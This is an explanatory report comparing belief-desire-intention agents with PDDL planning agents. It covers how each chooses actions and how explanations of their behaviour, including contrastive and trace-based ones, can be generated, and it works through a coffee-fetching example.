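# What BDI agents and PDDL planning agents can explain about their goals and plans, and what a formal account of explanation must specify

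## What are BDI agents and PDDL planning agents, and how does each choose what to do?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps explicit beliefs about its surroundings, explicit goals, and a library of ready-made plans. When an event occurs, the agent selects a plan that suits its current beliefs and commits to it, which makes that plan an intention. A PDDL planning agent builds a plan from individual actions instead of selecting one from a library. It has a model of the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes, and it searches that model for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. PDDL stands for Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for such models.

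BDI agents and PDDL planning agents are both forms of symbolic artificial intelligence, so a person can read their facts, goals and actions directly in the program. This makes them natural candidates for software that explains itself. However, they store different things, and an honest explanation can use only what an agent has stored or can recompute. How each agent chooses what to do therefore determines much of what it can later explain.

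### Where the BDI idea comes from

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, point out that the name BDI covers a philosophy of action, a logic and a family of programming frameworks. The philosophy came first, with Bratman (1987), whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treated intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, someone who intends to visit a friend on Friday can decide later whether to go by train or car. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a person needs a special reason to drop such a plan, has to fill in its gaps when the time comes, and has to keep it compatible with their other plans and beliefs.

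These demands are useful in practice because an agent that has settled on a plan has less to think about. On this basis, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it does.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Their example is air traffic management, for which they had a system on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system needs beliefs because no single sensor reading captures the wind and the traffic, and it needs desires to record its objectives and their priorities. But the wind may change while the system is still calculating, or halfway through a landing sequence. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, which takes time it may not have. An ordinary computer program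 would run to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff therefore have the system store its chosen course of action as a third component, the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

Their logic precisely defines belief, desire and intention using possible worlds, each of them a tree of possible futures. For every situation, the logic specifies which worlds the agent believes possible, which it desires to bring about and which it intends to bring about. It also distinguishes types of agent by their rules for giving up a commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent may drop a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent may also drop one when its desires change.

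System builders complained that nobody could compute efficiently with such logics, and working BDI systems use much simpler methods. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) trace these systems back to the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the earliest BDI systems implemented in software. Anand Rao later condensed this style of programming into a small abstract language, AgentSpeak. Its best-known implementation, Jason, also lets agents update their beliefs from what they perceive, which AgentSpeak leaves out, according to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025).

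Two simplifications matter for explanation. Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, the programmer fixes the plans in advance rather than having the agent compute them. Many applications also drop the distinction between desires and goals. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), which programs its robots in Jason, drops it because the robots adopt every desire as a goal at once. From here on, "goal" covers both.

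### How an AgentSpeak agent selects a plan

A plan in AgentSpeak has three parts, which programmers write as

`trigger : context <- body`

The trigger is an event in which the agent gains or loses a belief or a goal. The context condition states what the agent must believe for the plan to be applicable. The body lists the steps. According to *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026), the language allows actions, subgoals, tests of a belief, and additions to or deletions from the beliefs.

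A small task makes this concrete. In a story by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, someone in a university building needs coffee and has three places to get it. The kitchen has a free machine with poor coffee that works only with a staff card, either one's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has a pod machine in her office, which is usable only when she is in. A shop some buildings away sells very good coffee. Part of a plan library for this task looks as follows in AgentSpeak, where an exclamation mark signals a goal:

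```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable    <- !getKitchenCoffee.
+!getCoffee : annInOffice           <- !getOfficeCoffee.
+!getCoffee : haveMoney             <- !getShopCoffee.

+!getKitchenCoffee : true           <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen);


getCoffee(kitchen).
+!getStaffCard : ownCard            <- getOwnCard.
+!getStaffCard : colleagueAvailable <- getOthersCard.
```

(`getCoffee` on its own is a goal; `getCoffee(kitchen)`, with a place, is the action of working the machine.) Suppose that the agent has its own card and some money, that a colleague's card is available too, and that Ann is out. One turn of the reasoning cycle then goes like this:

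1. The agent takes an event from its queue. Here the event is `+!getCoffee`, the arrival of the goal of getting coffee.
2. It collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. The first three plans qualify.
3. It keeps the applicable plans, meaning those whose context condition follows from its current beliefs. Ann's absence rules out the office, which leaves the kitchen and the shop.
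4. It selects one applicable plan and commits to it. The plan is now an intention, which the agent holds as a stack of partly completed plans. Say it selects the kitchen.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention. If the step is an action, the agent performs it. If the step is a subgoal, the agent posts a new event, and the plan it selects for that event goes on top of the same stack.

The coffee agent selects a plan three times before it acts in the building, once each for `getCoffee`, `getKitchenCoffee` and `getStaffCard`. Its first action is to fetch its card.

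The agent does not look ahead in this cycle. When it commits to kitchen coffee, it has checked only that it believes a staff card is available, not that the later steps will work. BDI languages compensate by recovering from failure. In one variant of the story in *Why Bad Coffee?*, the agent sets off for Ann's office and finds that she has left for a meeting. The plan fails, so the agent backtracks to the last choice where it had an alternative and goes to the shop.

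AgentSpeak does not specify which applicable plan the agent selects in step 4, so Winikoff and colleagues add preferences between options. In their story, good coffee matters more than money or distance, so the agent goes to the shop when Ann is out. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the same situation but reverses the preferences, so that the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop and its own card to a colleague's. This second version is the better one to compare with a planner.

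Researchers who study explanation seldom work on the program text. They use a goal-plan tree, which shows how goals break down into alternatives, subgoals and actions. In Winikoff's definition each leaf is an action with a precondition and a postcondition. Every other node is a goal, and its type says whether the agent does all of its children (in a fixed order or in any order) or selects one of them. For the coffee task the tree is:

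```
getCoffee                                      [select one]
├─ getKitchenCoffee   if staffCardAvailable    [in sequence]
│  ├─ getStaffCard                             [select one]
│  │  ├─ getOwnCard      if ownCard
│  │  └─ getOthersCard   if colleagueAvailable
│  ├─ goto(kitchen)
│  └─ getCoffee(kitchen)
├─ getOfficeCoffee    if annInOffice           [in sequence]
│  ├─ goto(office)
│  ├─ getPod
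│  └─ getCoffee(office)
└─ getShopCoffee      if haveMoney             [in sequence]
   ├─ goto(shop)
   ├─ pay(shop)
   └─ getCoffee(shop)
```

The tree permits exactly four sequences of actions, two of which go through the kitchen. It also includes the preconditions and postconditions of actions, which the program does not. *AgentSpeaX* notes that the core syntax of AgentSpeak has no place for them, so someone has to supply them before any explanation can use them.

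### How a planning agent computes a plan

A planning agent starts from a problem with no recipes in it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the usual definition of a classical planning problem. It has four ingredients:

- a finite set *F* of fluents, which are facts that can be true at one moment and false at another, so that a state of the world is simply the set of fluents true in it;
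- a finite set *A* of actions, where each action *a* has a cost *c(a)*, a set of preconditions *pre(a)*, a set of fluents it makes true and a set of fluents it makes false;
- an initial state *I*;
- a goal *G*, which is a set of fluents that must hold at the end.

An agent can perform *a* in a state only if that state contains everything in *pre(a)*. The next state is the old one with the add effects put in and the delete effects taken out. A sequence of actions ⟨*a₁*, …, *aₙ*⟩ is a valid plan if the agent can perform each action in the state that results from the earlier ones, and if the final state contains *G*. The cost of a valid plan is the sum *c(a₁)* + … + *c(aₙ)*. A plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less. Some planners guarantee only a valid plan and others guarantee an optimal one, which matters when someone asks why the agent did not choose a lower-cost plan.

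The simplest way to find a plan is to search forward. The planner lists the actions possible in the initial state, tries one, lists the actions possible in the resulting state, and continues until it reaches a state that contains the goal. If a branch cannot reach the goal, the planner backs up and tries another action.

"Plan" therefore means two things. In AgentSpeak, it is a conditional recipe that may contain subgoals the agent has not yet decided how to reach. In PDDL planning, it is a complete sequence of actions that the planner computed for one occasion.

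The definition also builds in strong assumptions. Every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. An airport breaks both assumptions, which is one reason why BDI designers took to libraries. A library costs little to consult, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw. (Some BDI agents call a planner when the library has nothing to offer.)

A planning model of the coffee task needs the eight kinds of action below. Their preconditions and effects mostly follow the published tree. The costs are this report's own and are only illustrative.

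| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| getOwnCard | ownCard | haveCard | 1 |
| getOthersCard | colleagueAvailable | haveCard | 2 |
| goto(X) | at some other place Y | at(X), no longer at(Y) | 2 |
| getCoffee(kitchen) | haveCard, at(kitchen) | haveCoffee | 1 |
| getPod | annInOffice, at(office) | havePod | 1 |
| getCoffee(office) | havePod, at(office) | haveCoffee | 1 |
| pay(shop) | haveMoney, at(shop) | paid | 5 |
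| getCoffee(shop) | paid, at(shop) | haveCoffee | 1 |

In PDDL, one of these actions and the problem itself look like this:

```
(:action getCoffee-shop
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at shop) (paid))
  :effect (and (haveCoffee) (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:init (at desk) (ownCard) (colleagueAvailable) (haveMoney)
       (= (total-cost) 0))
(:goal (haveCoffee))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
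```

PDDL treats whatever the initial state leaves out as false, so Ann is out. The sequence goto(office), getPod, getCoffee(office) is then not a valid plan, because the agent cannot perform its second step. Three ways of getting coffee remain:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| getOwnCard, goto(kitchen), getCoffee(kitchen) | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| getOthersCard, goto(kitchen), getCoffee(kitchen) | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
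| goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop) | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 |

An optimal planner returns a plan of cost 4. The BDI agent with the preferences given earlier also goes to the kitchen with its own card, so an onlooker could not tell the two agents apart.

The PDDL translation adds the fluent `paid`, which is not in the published tree. The tree requires only that the agent be at the shop before it gets coffee there. This is enough because the tree's fixed sequence puts `pay(shop)` first. A planner orders actions only as their preconditions require, so without `paid` it would return walking to the shop and taking the coffee, at a cost of 3, as the optimal plan.

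The order of steps in the kitchen plan shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The agent could instead walk to the kitchen first and get out its card there. That sequence is valid and also costs 4, so the model contains no reason for getting the card first. In the tree, the card comes first because the programmer put it first, and neither the program nor the tree records why. The planner also has far more options than the tree's four sequences, including a valid but wasteful one, at cost 6, that goes to the shop on the way to the kitchen.

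Taste is harder to represent in the planning model. All three coffees make the same fluent true, so the planner treats them as equally good and compares only their costs. A modeller who cares about quality would have to add more than 4 to the cost of `getCoffee(kitchen)` to make the planner choose the shop, but a reader couldn't tell from the number that it stood for bad coffee rather than, say, a slow machine.

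### Goals to do and goals to be

The word "goal" also has different meanings for the two kinds of agent. It can mean a procedure to carry out (a goal to do) or a state to reach (a goal to be). Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, call these the procedural and declarative aspects of a goal and observe that BDI systems treat goals as events that trigger plans. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, attribute the long-standing gap between logics of agency and agent programming languages to this neglect of the state to be reached.

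An AgentSpeak goal can look like a state when it is not one. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) uses the example of a household robot with the goal `!has(owner,beer)`. The name suggests the condition that the owner has a beer, but the interpreter only matches the goal against the triggers in the plan library, as it would with a goal called `!g17`.

According to Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, the agent loses the ability to check whether the goal has already been achieved, has become impossible, or interferes with another goal. If someone handed the coffee agent a cup of coffee on its way to the kitchen, the AgentSpeak program above would still make a second one. If the kitchen machine ran but produced nothing, the program would finish its plan and treat the goal as achieved. A planning agent has `haveCoffee` as its goal and can compare that with the current state, if someone has programmed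 it to keep checking while it acts.

A BDI agent can also be given a goal to be. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues propose Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), with which a programmer can tell the agent to achieve the state *s* using the set of plans *P* and to give up if *f* becomes true. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, get a similar effect in plain AgentSpeak by writing plans to a pattern. For the coffee agent, a programmer could add a plan for `getCoffee` that applies when the agent already has coffee and does nothing, and could end the other plans with a test that the coffee is there. The agent would then have a goal to be, but only because the programmer wrote these checks by hand.

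The middle of the tree matters most for explanation. "Get kitchen coffee" is a goal of the BDI agent, with a name and a context condition, and the agent adopts it at a definite moment between wanting coffee and fetching a card. It does not appear in the PDDL version, which has one goal, `haveCoffee`, and a list of actions. A person watching the planning agent may well describe it as going for kitchen coffee, but the observer supplies that description. The planning model has the advantage of giving the effects and cost of every action, so the agent can work out what would have happened on a course it never took, including one that no programmer thought of. With the AgentSpeak program, the agent can only identify alternatives among the other plans in its library.

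### Terms for talking about explanation

In the literature on explaining such agents, the explanandum is the action, plan or goal that somebody wants explained, for example that the agent fetched its own card. The foil is the alternative with which the person contrasts it, as in "why your own card *rather than a colleague's*?" People often have a foil in mind without naming it. The explainee is whoever receives the explanation, such as the coffee robot's owner, its programmer or another agent. Transparency is a property of the system as a whole, and means that relevant information about the causes of its behaviour can reach a given audience in a form that audience can use. Standards for transparency therefore have to name an audience, since a full log of the coffee agent's beliefs and plan selections might make it transparent to its programmer but not to the person waiting for the coffee.

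## How does a BDI agent answer the question why it did something?

A BDI agent can explain an action by listing the goals, beliefs and preferences that led to it. Winikoff and colleagues developed a general procedure for compiling this list from a goal-plan tree and the sequence of actions the agent performed. In 2026 Winikoff restated the procedure and extended it to questions like "why this rather than that?". The example is again the coffee agent, which got kitchen coffee with its own card. It could also have used a colleague's card or gone to the shop, but Ann was out.

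### What an explanation consists of

Winikoff defines an explanation as a set of explanatory factors, each of which takes one of these forms:

- a desire, `D:N`, where *N* is the name of a goal in the tree;
- a belief, `B:C`, where *C* is a condition on a node or a precondition of an action (`B:¬C` means that *C* did not hold);
- a valuing, `V:N₁<N₂`, meaning that the agent preferred option *N₂* to option *N₁*.

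Each factor also has a time tag, which Winikoff leaves out of the formulas for simplicity.

The three kinds come from psychology. People mostly explain deliberate behaviour by giving reasons, which Knobe and Malle divide into beliefs, desires and valuings. In psychology, a valuing is a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. Winikoff and colleagues argue that people will find a program's explanations easier to follow if the explanations use these familiar concepts, and cite experiments in which people explained the behaviour of robots in similar terms. A BDI agent already has beliefs and desires, so they only had to add valuings. The agent's valuings are narrower than those in psychology because they always compare two options, whereas a person can simply like snow.

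Earlier software used only beliefs and goals, and took them from fixed positions in the tree. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues wanted virtual firefighters in a training simulation to explain their actions to trainees. Listing every goal and belief behind an action would take too long, so they considered only a few candidates: the goals one and two levels above the action, the beliefs at those levels, and the goal or action that comes next. After three studies with people, they recommended giving the goal and the belief directly above the action. If the action is one of several alternatives, they recommended the goal two levels up instead, because the goal directly above might add little, as when an agent says it is cycling to the shop because it wants to go to the shop.

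Under this scheme, the coffee agent would explain fetching its card by saying that it has its own card and wants kitchen coffee. This explanation is short, but it leaves out the colleague's card, the shop and Ann. Even shorter explanations seem too short. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, tried single-element explanations on a pancake-making agent and concluded that every action needed something besides its parent goal. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found no support for giving only one element.

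Winikoff objects that this earlier work relied on fixed patterns and did not draw on evidence about how people explain themselves. The second objection is a little harsh, since Harbers and colleagues do cite Malle's research to support using beliefs and goals. But without valuings, their agents cannot explain a choice between two available options.

### The rules, applied to the agent's own card

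To explain an action *X*, the procedure looks at *X* and at its ancestors, meaning all the goals above it in the tree. If the agent never did *X*, the answer is simply "I didn't". Otherwise the explanation is the union of five sets, which in slightly simplified notation are:

```
E(X) =  { D:N        | N is above X and is not a choice node }
     ∪  { B:c        | c is a precondition of X or of an earlier action,
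                       and no step that must come earlier supplied c }
     ∪  { B:cond(N)  | N is X or is above X }
     ∪  { B:¬cond(S) | S is an option not taken at a choice node above X,
                       and cond(S) did not hold }
     ∪  { V:S<N      | S is an option not taken at a choice node above X,
                       cond(S) held, and the agent took N instead }
```

A choice node is a goal for which the agent selects one of the children. For the question "why did you get your own card?", the five lines work out as follows:

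1. *Goals above the action.* `getOwnCard` has three ancestors: `getStaffCard`, `getKitchenCoffee` and `getCoffee`. Winikoff leaves out choice nodes because the option below them is more informative ("I want kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I want coffee"). `getStaffCard` and `getCoffee` are choice nodes, so the only desire is `D:getKitchenCoffee`.
2. *Preconditions.* The agent could not have reached *X* unless the preconditions of *X* and of all earlier actions had been met. Getting the card was the agent's first action, and its precondition gives `B:ownCard`.
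3. *Conditions on the path.* The agent could take this path through the tree only because the conditions along it held. `getOwnCard` has the condition `ownCard`, which is already in the set, and `getKitchenCoffee` adds `B:staffCardAvailable`.
4. *Conditions that ruled out other options.* Ann's absence ruled out office coffee, which gives `B:¬annInOffice`.
5. *Preferences over options that were available.* The agent could have used a colleague's card or gone to the shop. This gives `V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard` and `V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee`.

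The full answer therefore has six factors:

| Factor | In English |
|---|---|
| `D:getKitchenCoffee` | I wanted kitchen coffee. |
| `B:ownCard` | I had my own card. |
| `B:staffCardAvailable` | A staff card was available. |
| `B:¬annInOffice` | Ann was not in her office. |
| `V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard` | I preferred my own card to a colleague's. |
| `V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee` | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. |

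A precondition does not count as a reason for an action if an earlier step made it true and the tree fixes the order of the steps. For example, to work the kitchen machine, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen. Both are true only because it has just fetched the card and walked there, so neither counts as a reason. If the agent merely happened to do one step before another, the precondition stays in the explanation.

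The type of choice node determines how much the explanation includes about the options the agent did not take. Both choices in the coffee example are of type `one`, where the agent may select any option whose condition holds. At a `sone` node, the agent considers the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. The explanation then gives only the failed conditions of the earlier options, and no valuings. At an `xone` node, at most one condition can hold, so once one does, the others must have failed and the explanation leaves them out.

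If the programmer had made `getStaffCard` a `sone` node with the agent's own card first, the answer would have five factors and would not include the colleague's card. This is fine for a listener who knows the order of the options, but for anyone else the answer omits a preference that the programmer built into that order.

The 2022 version has two further kinds of factor that the 2026 version leaves out. The first kind states what an action prepares for, as in "I need to be in the kitchen in order to get coffee". Without these, the agent gives the same five reasons for walking to the kitchen as for working the machine there. The second kind records failed attempts. In the variant where Ann has left for a meeting, the agent can explain its trip to the shop by saying that it has money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried and failed to get pod coffee.

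### "Rather than a colleague's card?"

The person asking may not need all six factors if they only want to know why the agent did not borrow a card. Winikoff's 2026 extension uses the foil, here `getOthersCard`, to filter the full explanation. The agent still explains what it did, but leaves out any factor that has no bearing on why it did not do `getOthersCard` instead.

The filter makes three changes to the rules:

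- Goals that are above both *X* and the foil drop out, along with their conditions. The agent would have pursued them either way.
- The preconditions of earlier actions drop out. Winikoff appeals here to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to make their contributions to a conversation relevant. Someone who asks "why *X* and not *F*?" implies that *X* was the first thing to surprise them, so the steps before it need no explanation.
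- Failed conditions and preferences count only from the point where the paths to *X* and the foil part. That point is their closest common ancestor, the lowest goal that is above both.

`getOwnCard` and `getOthersCard` both sit directly below `getStaffCard`, so they share all their ancestors. The desire for kitchen coffee drops out, as does the belief that a staff card was available. Ann and the shop drop out too, because they belong to the choice at `getCoffee`, above the point where the paths part. Two factors remain:

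```
{ B:ownCard, V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard }
```

In English: "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's."

How many factors the filter removes depends on where the two paths diverge. If the person had asked "why get your own card rather than go to the shop?", the closest common ancestor would have been `getCoffee`, at the top of the tree, and the agent would have given all six factors. These include Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card over the colleague's, which have nothing to do with the shop. The filter keeps them because it retains every untaken option at the node where the paths diverge, and every choice below that node on the path to *X*. A stricter filter could keep only the comparison with the foil's own branch.

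The filter also uses the position of conditions in the tree and does not compare their content. Davies and Esfandiari describe it as removing whatever the action and the foil have in common. In their example, a household robot finds no beer in the fridge and orders some instead of taking one, and they reduce a four-factor explanation to the single belief that no beer was available. But the plans for ordering and taking beer both require the robot to be at the fridge. Under Winikoff's formula, the belief that the robot is at the fridge would stay in the answer unless the programmer had attached it to a goal above both plans.

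### When the person does not name a foil

If someone just asks "why did you get your own card?", the agent can consider every foil they might have had in mind. It keeps a factor if the factor belongs in the answer for at least one of those foils. In symbols, with *vf(X)* for the set of valid foils of *X*:

`E(X rather than ?) = the union of E(X rather than F) over all F in vf(X)`

Intuitively, a valid foil *F* is an action that the agent did not do but could have done instead of *X*. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible sequences of actions. Winikoff's simpler test requires that the closest common ancestor of *X* and *F* in the tree be a choice node, and that *X* and *F* each be a possible first action of their branch below it.

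By this test, `getOwnCard` has three valid foils: `getOthersCard`, `goto(office)` and `goto(shop)`. `goto(office)` counts even though Ann was out, because the test does not depend on whether conditions held. That seems right, since a person who does not know that Ann is out may well wonder why the agent did not go to her. But the answer for `goto(shop)` contains all six factors, so the union of the three answers does too. The agent can therefore give a shorter answer here only if the person asks specifically about `getOthersCard`.

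The test gives an odd result one step later, when `goto(kitchen)` has no valid foil because the agent has already fetched a card and so cannot be at the first step of any branch. The union is therefore empty, and an onlooker who first notices the agent in the corridor and asks why it is going to the kitchen would get no reasons from this version, though the full version gives five. If the onlooker names the shop as the foil, the formula gives four reasons: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, Ann was out, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop.

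### How much shorter contrastive explanations are

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 random goal-plan trees. The settings roughly follow a 22-node tree for making pancakes from the work of Broekens and colleagues:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a node below the root is an action | 0.5 |
| Maximum depth | 5 |
| Children of each goal | 2 to 5 |
| Minimum size of a tree | 20 nodes |

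For each action in each tree, the program generated a sequence of actions that included it and marked conditions as true or false to fit that sequence. At a `one` node, for instance, the program made the option on the path available and randomly set whether the others were. The program then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

Once full explanations passed about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly flat, so the difference in length grew as full explanations got longer. The rules suggest a reason for this. A full explanation includes factors from every earlier action and from every choice between the action and the top of the tree. A contrastive explanation ignores the earlier actions and everything above the point where the paths diverge, so a longer history or a deeper tree need not make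 it longer.

Winikoff found that the filter also shortened answers substantially on two trees that were not randomly generated. Both come from the Intention Progression Competition, a contest for BDI agent software. One controls an elevator and the other is a logistics application. However, the test measures only length. The conditions in the random trees are arbitrary labels, so nobody could judge from them whether the filter keeps the right factors. The reduction also varies a lot around the median. For the coffee agent, the answer shrinks from six factors to two with one foil but does not shrink at all with another. Winikoff's experiment with people gave mixed results on whether the shorter answers serve them better.

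### What the method takes for granted

The rules need a goal-plan tree, and how the programmer arranges it affects the explanation. Harbers and colleagues warn that two goal hierarchies can produce the same behaviour but different explanations, and this is also true of Winikoff's rules. Suppose the programmer had dropped `getStaffCard` and put four options directly under `getCoffee`: kitchen coffee with one's own card, kitchen coffee with a colleague's card, office coffee and shop coffee. The agent could still perform the same four sequences of actions. But the paths to `getOwnCard` and `getOthersCard` would split at the top of the tree, and the answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" would contain five factors instead of two, including factors about Ann and the shop. A short contrastive answer therefore depends on the programmer having grouped similar options.

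The agent also needs a record of which conditions held when it made each choice. It cannot reliably work this out afterwards from its current beliefs, because Ann may be back in her office by the time someone asks. The record must cover the options the agent did not take as well. An interpreter that stops at the first applicable plan never evaluates the conditions of the remaining plans, so it has nothing to record about them.

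Finally, the method assumes that the agent chooses according to preferences. In the 2022 version, the programmer annotates each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and specifies which of these matters most. The agent can then explain its preference, for example by saying that it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. The 2026 formulas omit these annotations, though Winikoff notes that they are easy to add.

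A valuing has a weaker basis than its wording suggests, because the formula for valuings does not use a preference order. Under the formula, an agent preferred the option it took whenever another was available. Explanations generated from the random trees therefore include valuings, even though the trees contain no preferences. Similarly, a coffee agent that picked its own card at random from the two would still explain that it preferred that card. The inference is safe if preferences decide the agent's choices, but AgentSpeak does not require this. Davies and Esfandiari point out that the reason for a selection might instead be the order of the plans, a priority or a tie-breaking rule, which the agent platform would have to record.

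## How can a BDI explanation be tied to what the agent actually did?

A goal-plan tree shows everything an agent could do, but people usually ask about one thing it did. Suppose the coffee agent goes to the kitchen twice in one day. In the morning, Ann is out. In the afternoon, she is in her office, but the agent prefers kitchen coffee to hers. The correct answer to "why did you go to the kitchen?" includes Ann's absence for the morning trip and the preference for the afternoon trip. The tree has only one node for `goto(kitchen)`, so it does not distinguish the two trips.

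Failure and recursion cause similar problems. The tree looks the same whether the agent went straight to the shop or first tried Ann's office without success. BDI programs can also contain recursive plans, which post their own goal again as a step, so the full tree for such a plan would be infinite.

To explain a particular action, a program therefore needs an execution trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's events, beliefs, plan selections and actions. One can also use the trace to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what actually produced the behaviour.

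### Finding the choices that mattered

A trace contains more than people want to read, so we need to define which parts of it explain an action. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) proposes the general principle that an action is explained by an earlier point in the run where the agent had a choice and a different choice would not have led to the action.

By this principle, a method for answering a type of question is complete if it can find every such point. Winikoff left stating and proving a completeness result to future work, and one of the definitions is deliberately incomplete. An agent holds a belief partly because no later step undid it, but a programmer does not want to hear about every step that left the belief in place.

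For the question "why did you do step *S*?", the answer has three parts:

```
why(S) =  the agent posted the event e
       ∧  the agent selected plan P, which contains S, for e
       ∧  every step before S in P succeeded
```

The explanation for the second part is that the context condition of *P* held and every earlier plan for the same event either did not apply or had already failed. This covers backtracking, since an earlier plan's failure counts as a reason for choosing *P*. The programmer can then ask "why?" again about any part of the answer and work back through the run.

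In Winikoff's example, an agent has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. It picks up a blue block and then tries to pick up a second one while still holding the first. The programmer finds the bug with four questions:

1. *Why did you try to pick up that block?* The plan for fetching a block applied. One of its conditions was that the agent was not holding that particular block.
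2. *Why didn't you go to the drop-off point instead?* The agent did go there, but only afterwards.
3. *Why did you believe the plan's condition?* It became true when the agent put down the previous block.
4. *Why did you believe that you were not holding that block?* This had been true since the start of the run.

The last answer leads the programmer to recheck the condition. The plan should apply only when the agent is not holding any block.

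Winikoff took the idea from the Whyline, a tool by Ko and Myers for ordinary programs. In one test, the Whyline cut programmers' debugging time by a factor of eight. Winikoff expected substantial benefits for agent programs too, but did not test the method with programmers.

### What the trace has to contain

Winikoff's 2017 definitions assume that the agent finishes one plan before it turns to another, but many BDI agents switch between intentions. If the coffee agent also delivers mail, it may select several mail plans between choosing kitchen coffee and reaching the kitchen. A program that looked only for the latest plan selection would then explain the walk to the kitchen by a mail plan. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues solve this in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* by giving every intention a number and storing that number with each event.

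Taken together, the methods in this area need the following records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every change in the agent's beliefs, with its time | Did a condition hold when the agent made its choice? |
| Each goal, and the plan or event it came from | What was the action for? |
| The applicable plans, and the one the agent selected | What else could the agent have done? |
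| The reason for the selection, such as a preference or the order of the plans | Why this plan and not another applicable one? |
| Each action, and whether it succeeded | Did the agent turn to this plan only after a failure? |
| The number of the intention behind each event | Which plan did the action belong to? |
| The preconditions and effects of actions | Which conditions did the agent bring about itself? |

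The last row comes from a separate description of the environment, not from the run. Winikoff wrote the preconditions and effects there because AgentSpeak programs leave them out.

Recording all this could slow the agent down, especially if the program stored the agent's full state at every step. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* presents a method that avoids this by storing only changes in beliefs and goals. A debugger can reconstruct any earlier state from these changes, and in tests the recording did not affect how programs ran. Koeman and colleagues reused this method for Gwendolen, another BDI language, and added events for selecting plans and handling intentions.

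Koeman and colleagues also wanted end users to understand the answers. Unless the user asks for more, their explanations stop at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention. They also leave out the fact that earlier steps succeeded. A dictionary written for each application then turns program symbols into English. For example, for a drone that inspects oil rigs, `enactRoute(route2, t2)` becomes "enact route2 with target t2". The drone's developers said that such explanations would be useful to its operators, who are experts, but Koeman and colleagues did not test them with the operators.

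### AgentSpeaX: the rules for factors, with times

In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues rewrote the tree-based rules to work on traces and called the result AgentSpeaX. An explanation is still a set of desires, beliefs and valuings, but each factor now includes the time when it contributed.

Suppose someone asks about a step *x*, which can be an action, a subgoal, a test or a change of belief. AgentSpeaX looks for every plan *P* that the agent was carrying out when it did *x*, including the plans higher up that led to *P*. For each of them, it goes back to the time *s* when the agent selected *P* and adds:

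- the goal for which the agent selected *P*;
- the context condition of *P*, which held at *s*;
- the failure of any other plan's context condition, if that plan was for the same goal;
- a valuing for any other plan that was applicable at *s*, if the agent preferred *P* to it.

The fourth rule is stricter than its tree-based predecessor because it requires an actual preference, though it doesn't specify the preference's form. Jason agents take the first applicable plan in program order, as at a `sone` node, so for these agents AgentSpeaX cites the failed conditions of earlier plans. It adds valuings only if it has separate information about preferences.

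Like the tree-based rules, AgentSpeaX also cites the precondition of *x*, minus the parts that the agent's earlier steps had already made true. The remainder, called the residual, is empty for the kitchen machine because the agent fetched its card and walked there itself. If the machine also had to be switched on, `machineOn` would remain and count as a reason.

To compute the residual, the published algorithm writes the precondition as a list of alternatives, strikes out the facts that earlier steps established, and joins whatever is left with "or". The result is wrong if the earlier steps have fully satisfied one of the alternatives. Suppose the machine accepts a card or a token, and the agent has fetched its card but has no token. The algorithm strikes out `haveCard`, discards the alternative that is now empty, and returns `haveToken`, so the explanation would cite a belief the agent never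 had. A simple fix is to make the whole residual empty once any alternative is empty.

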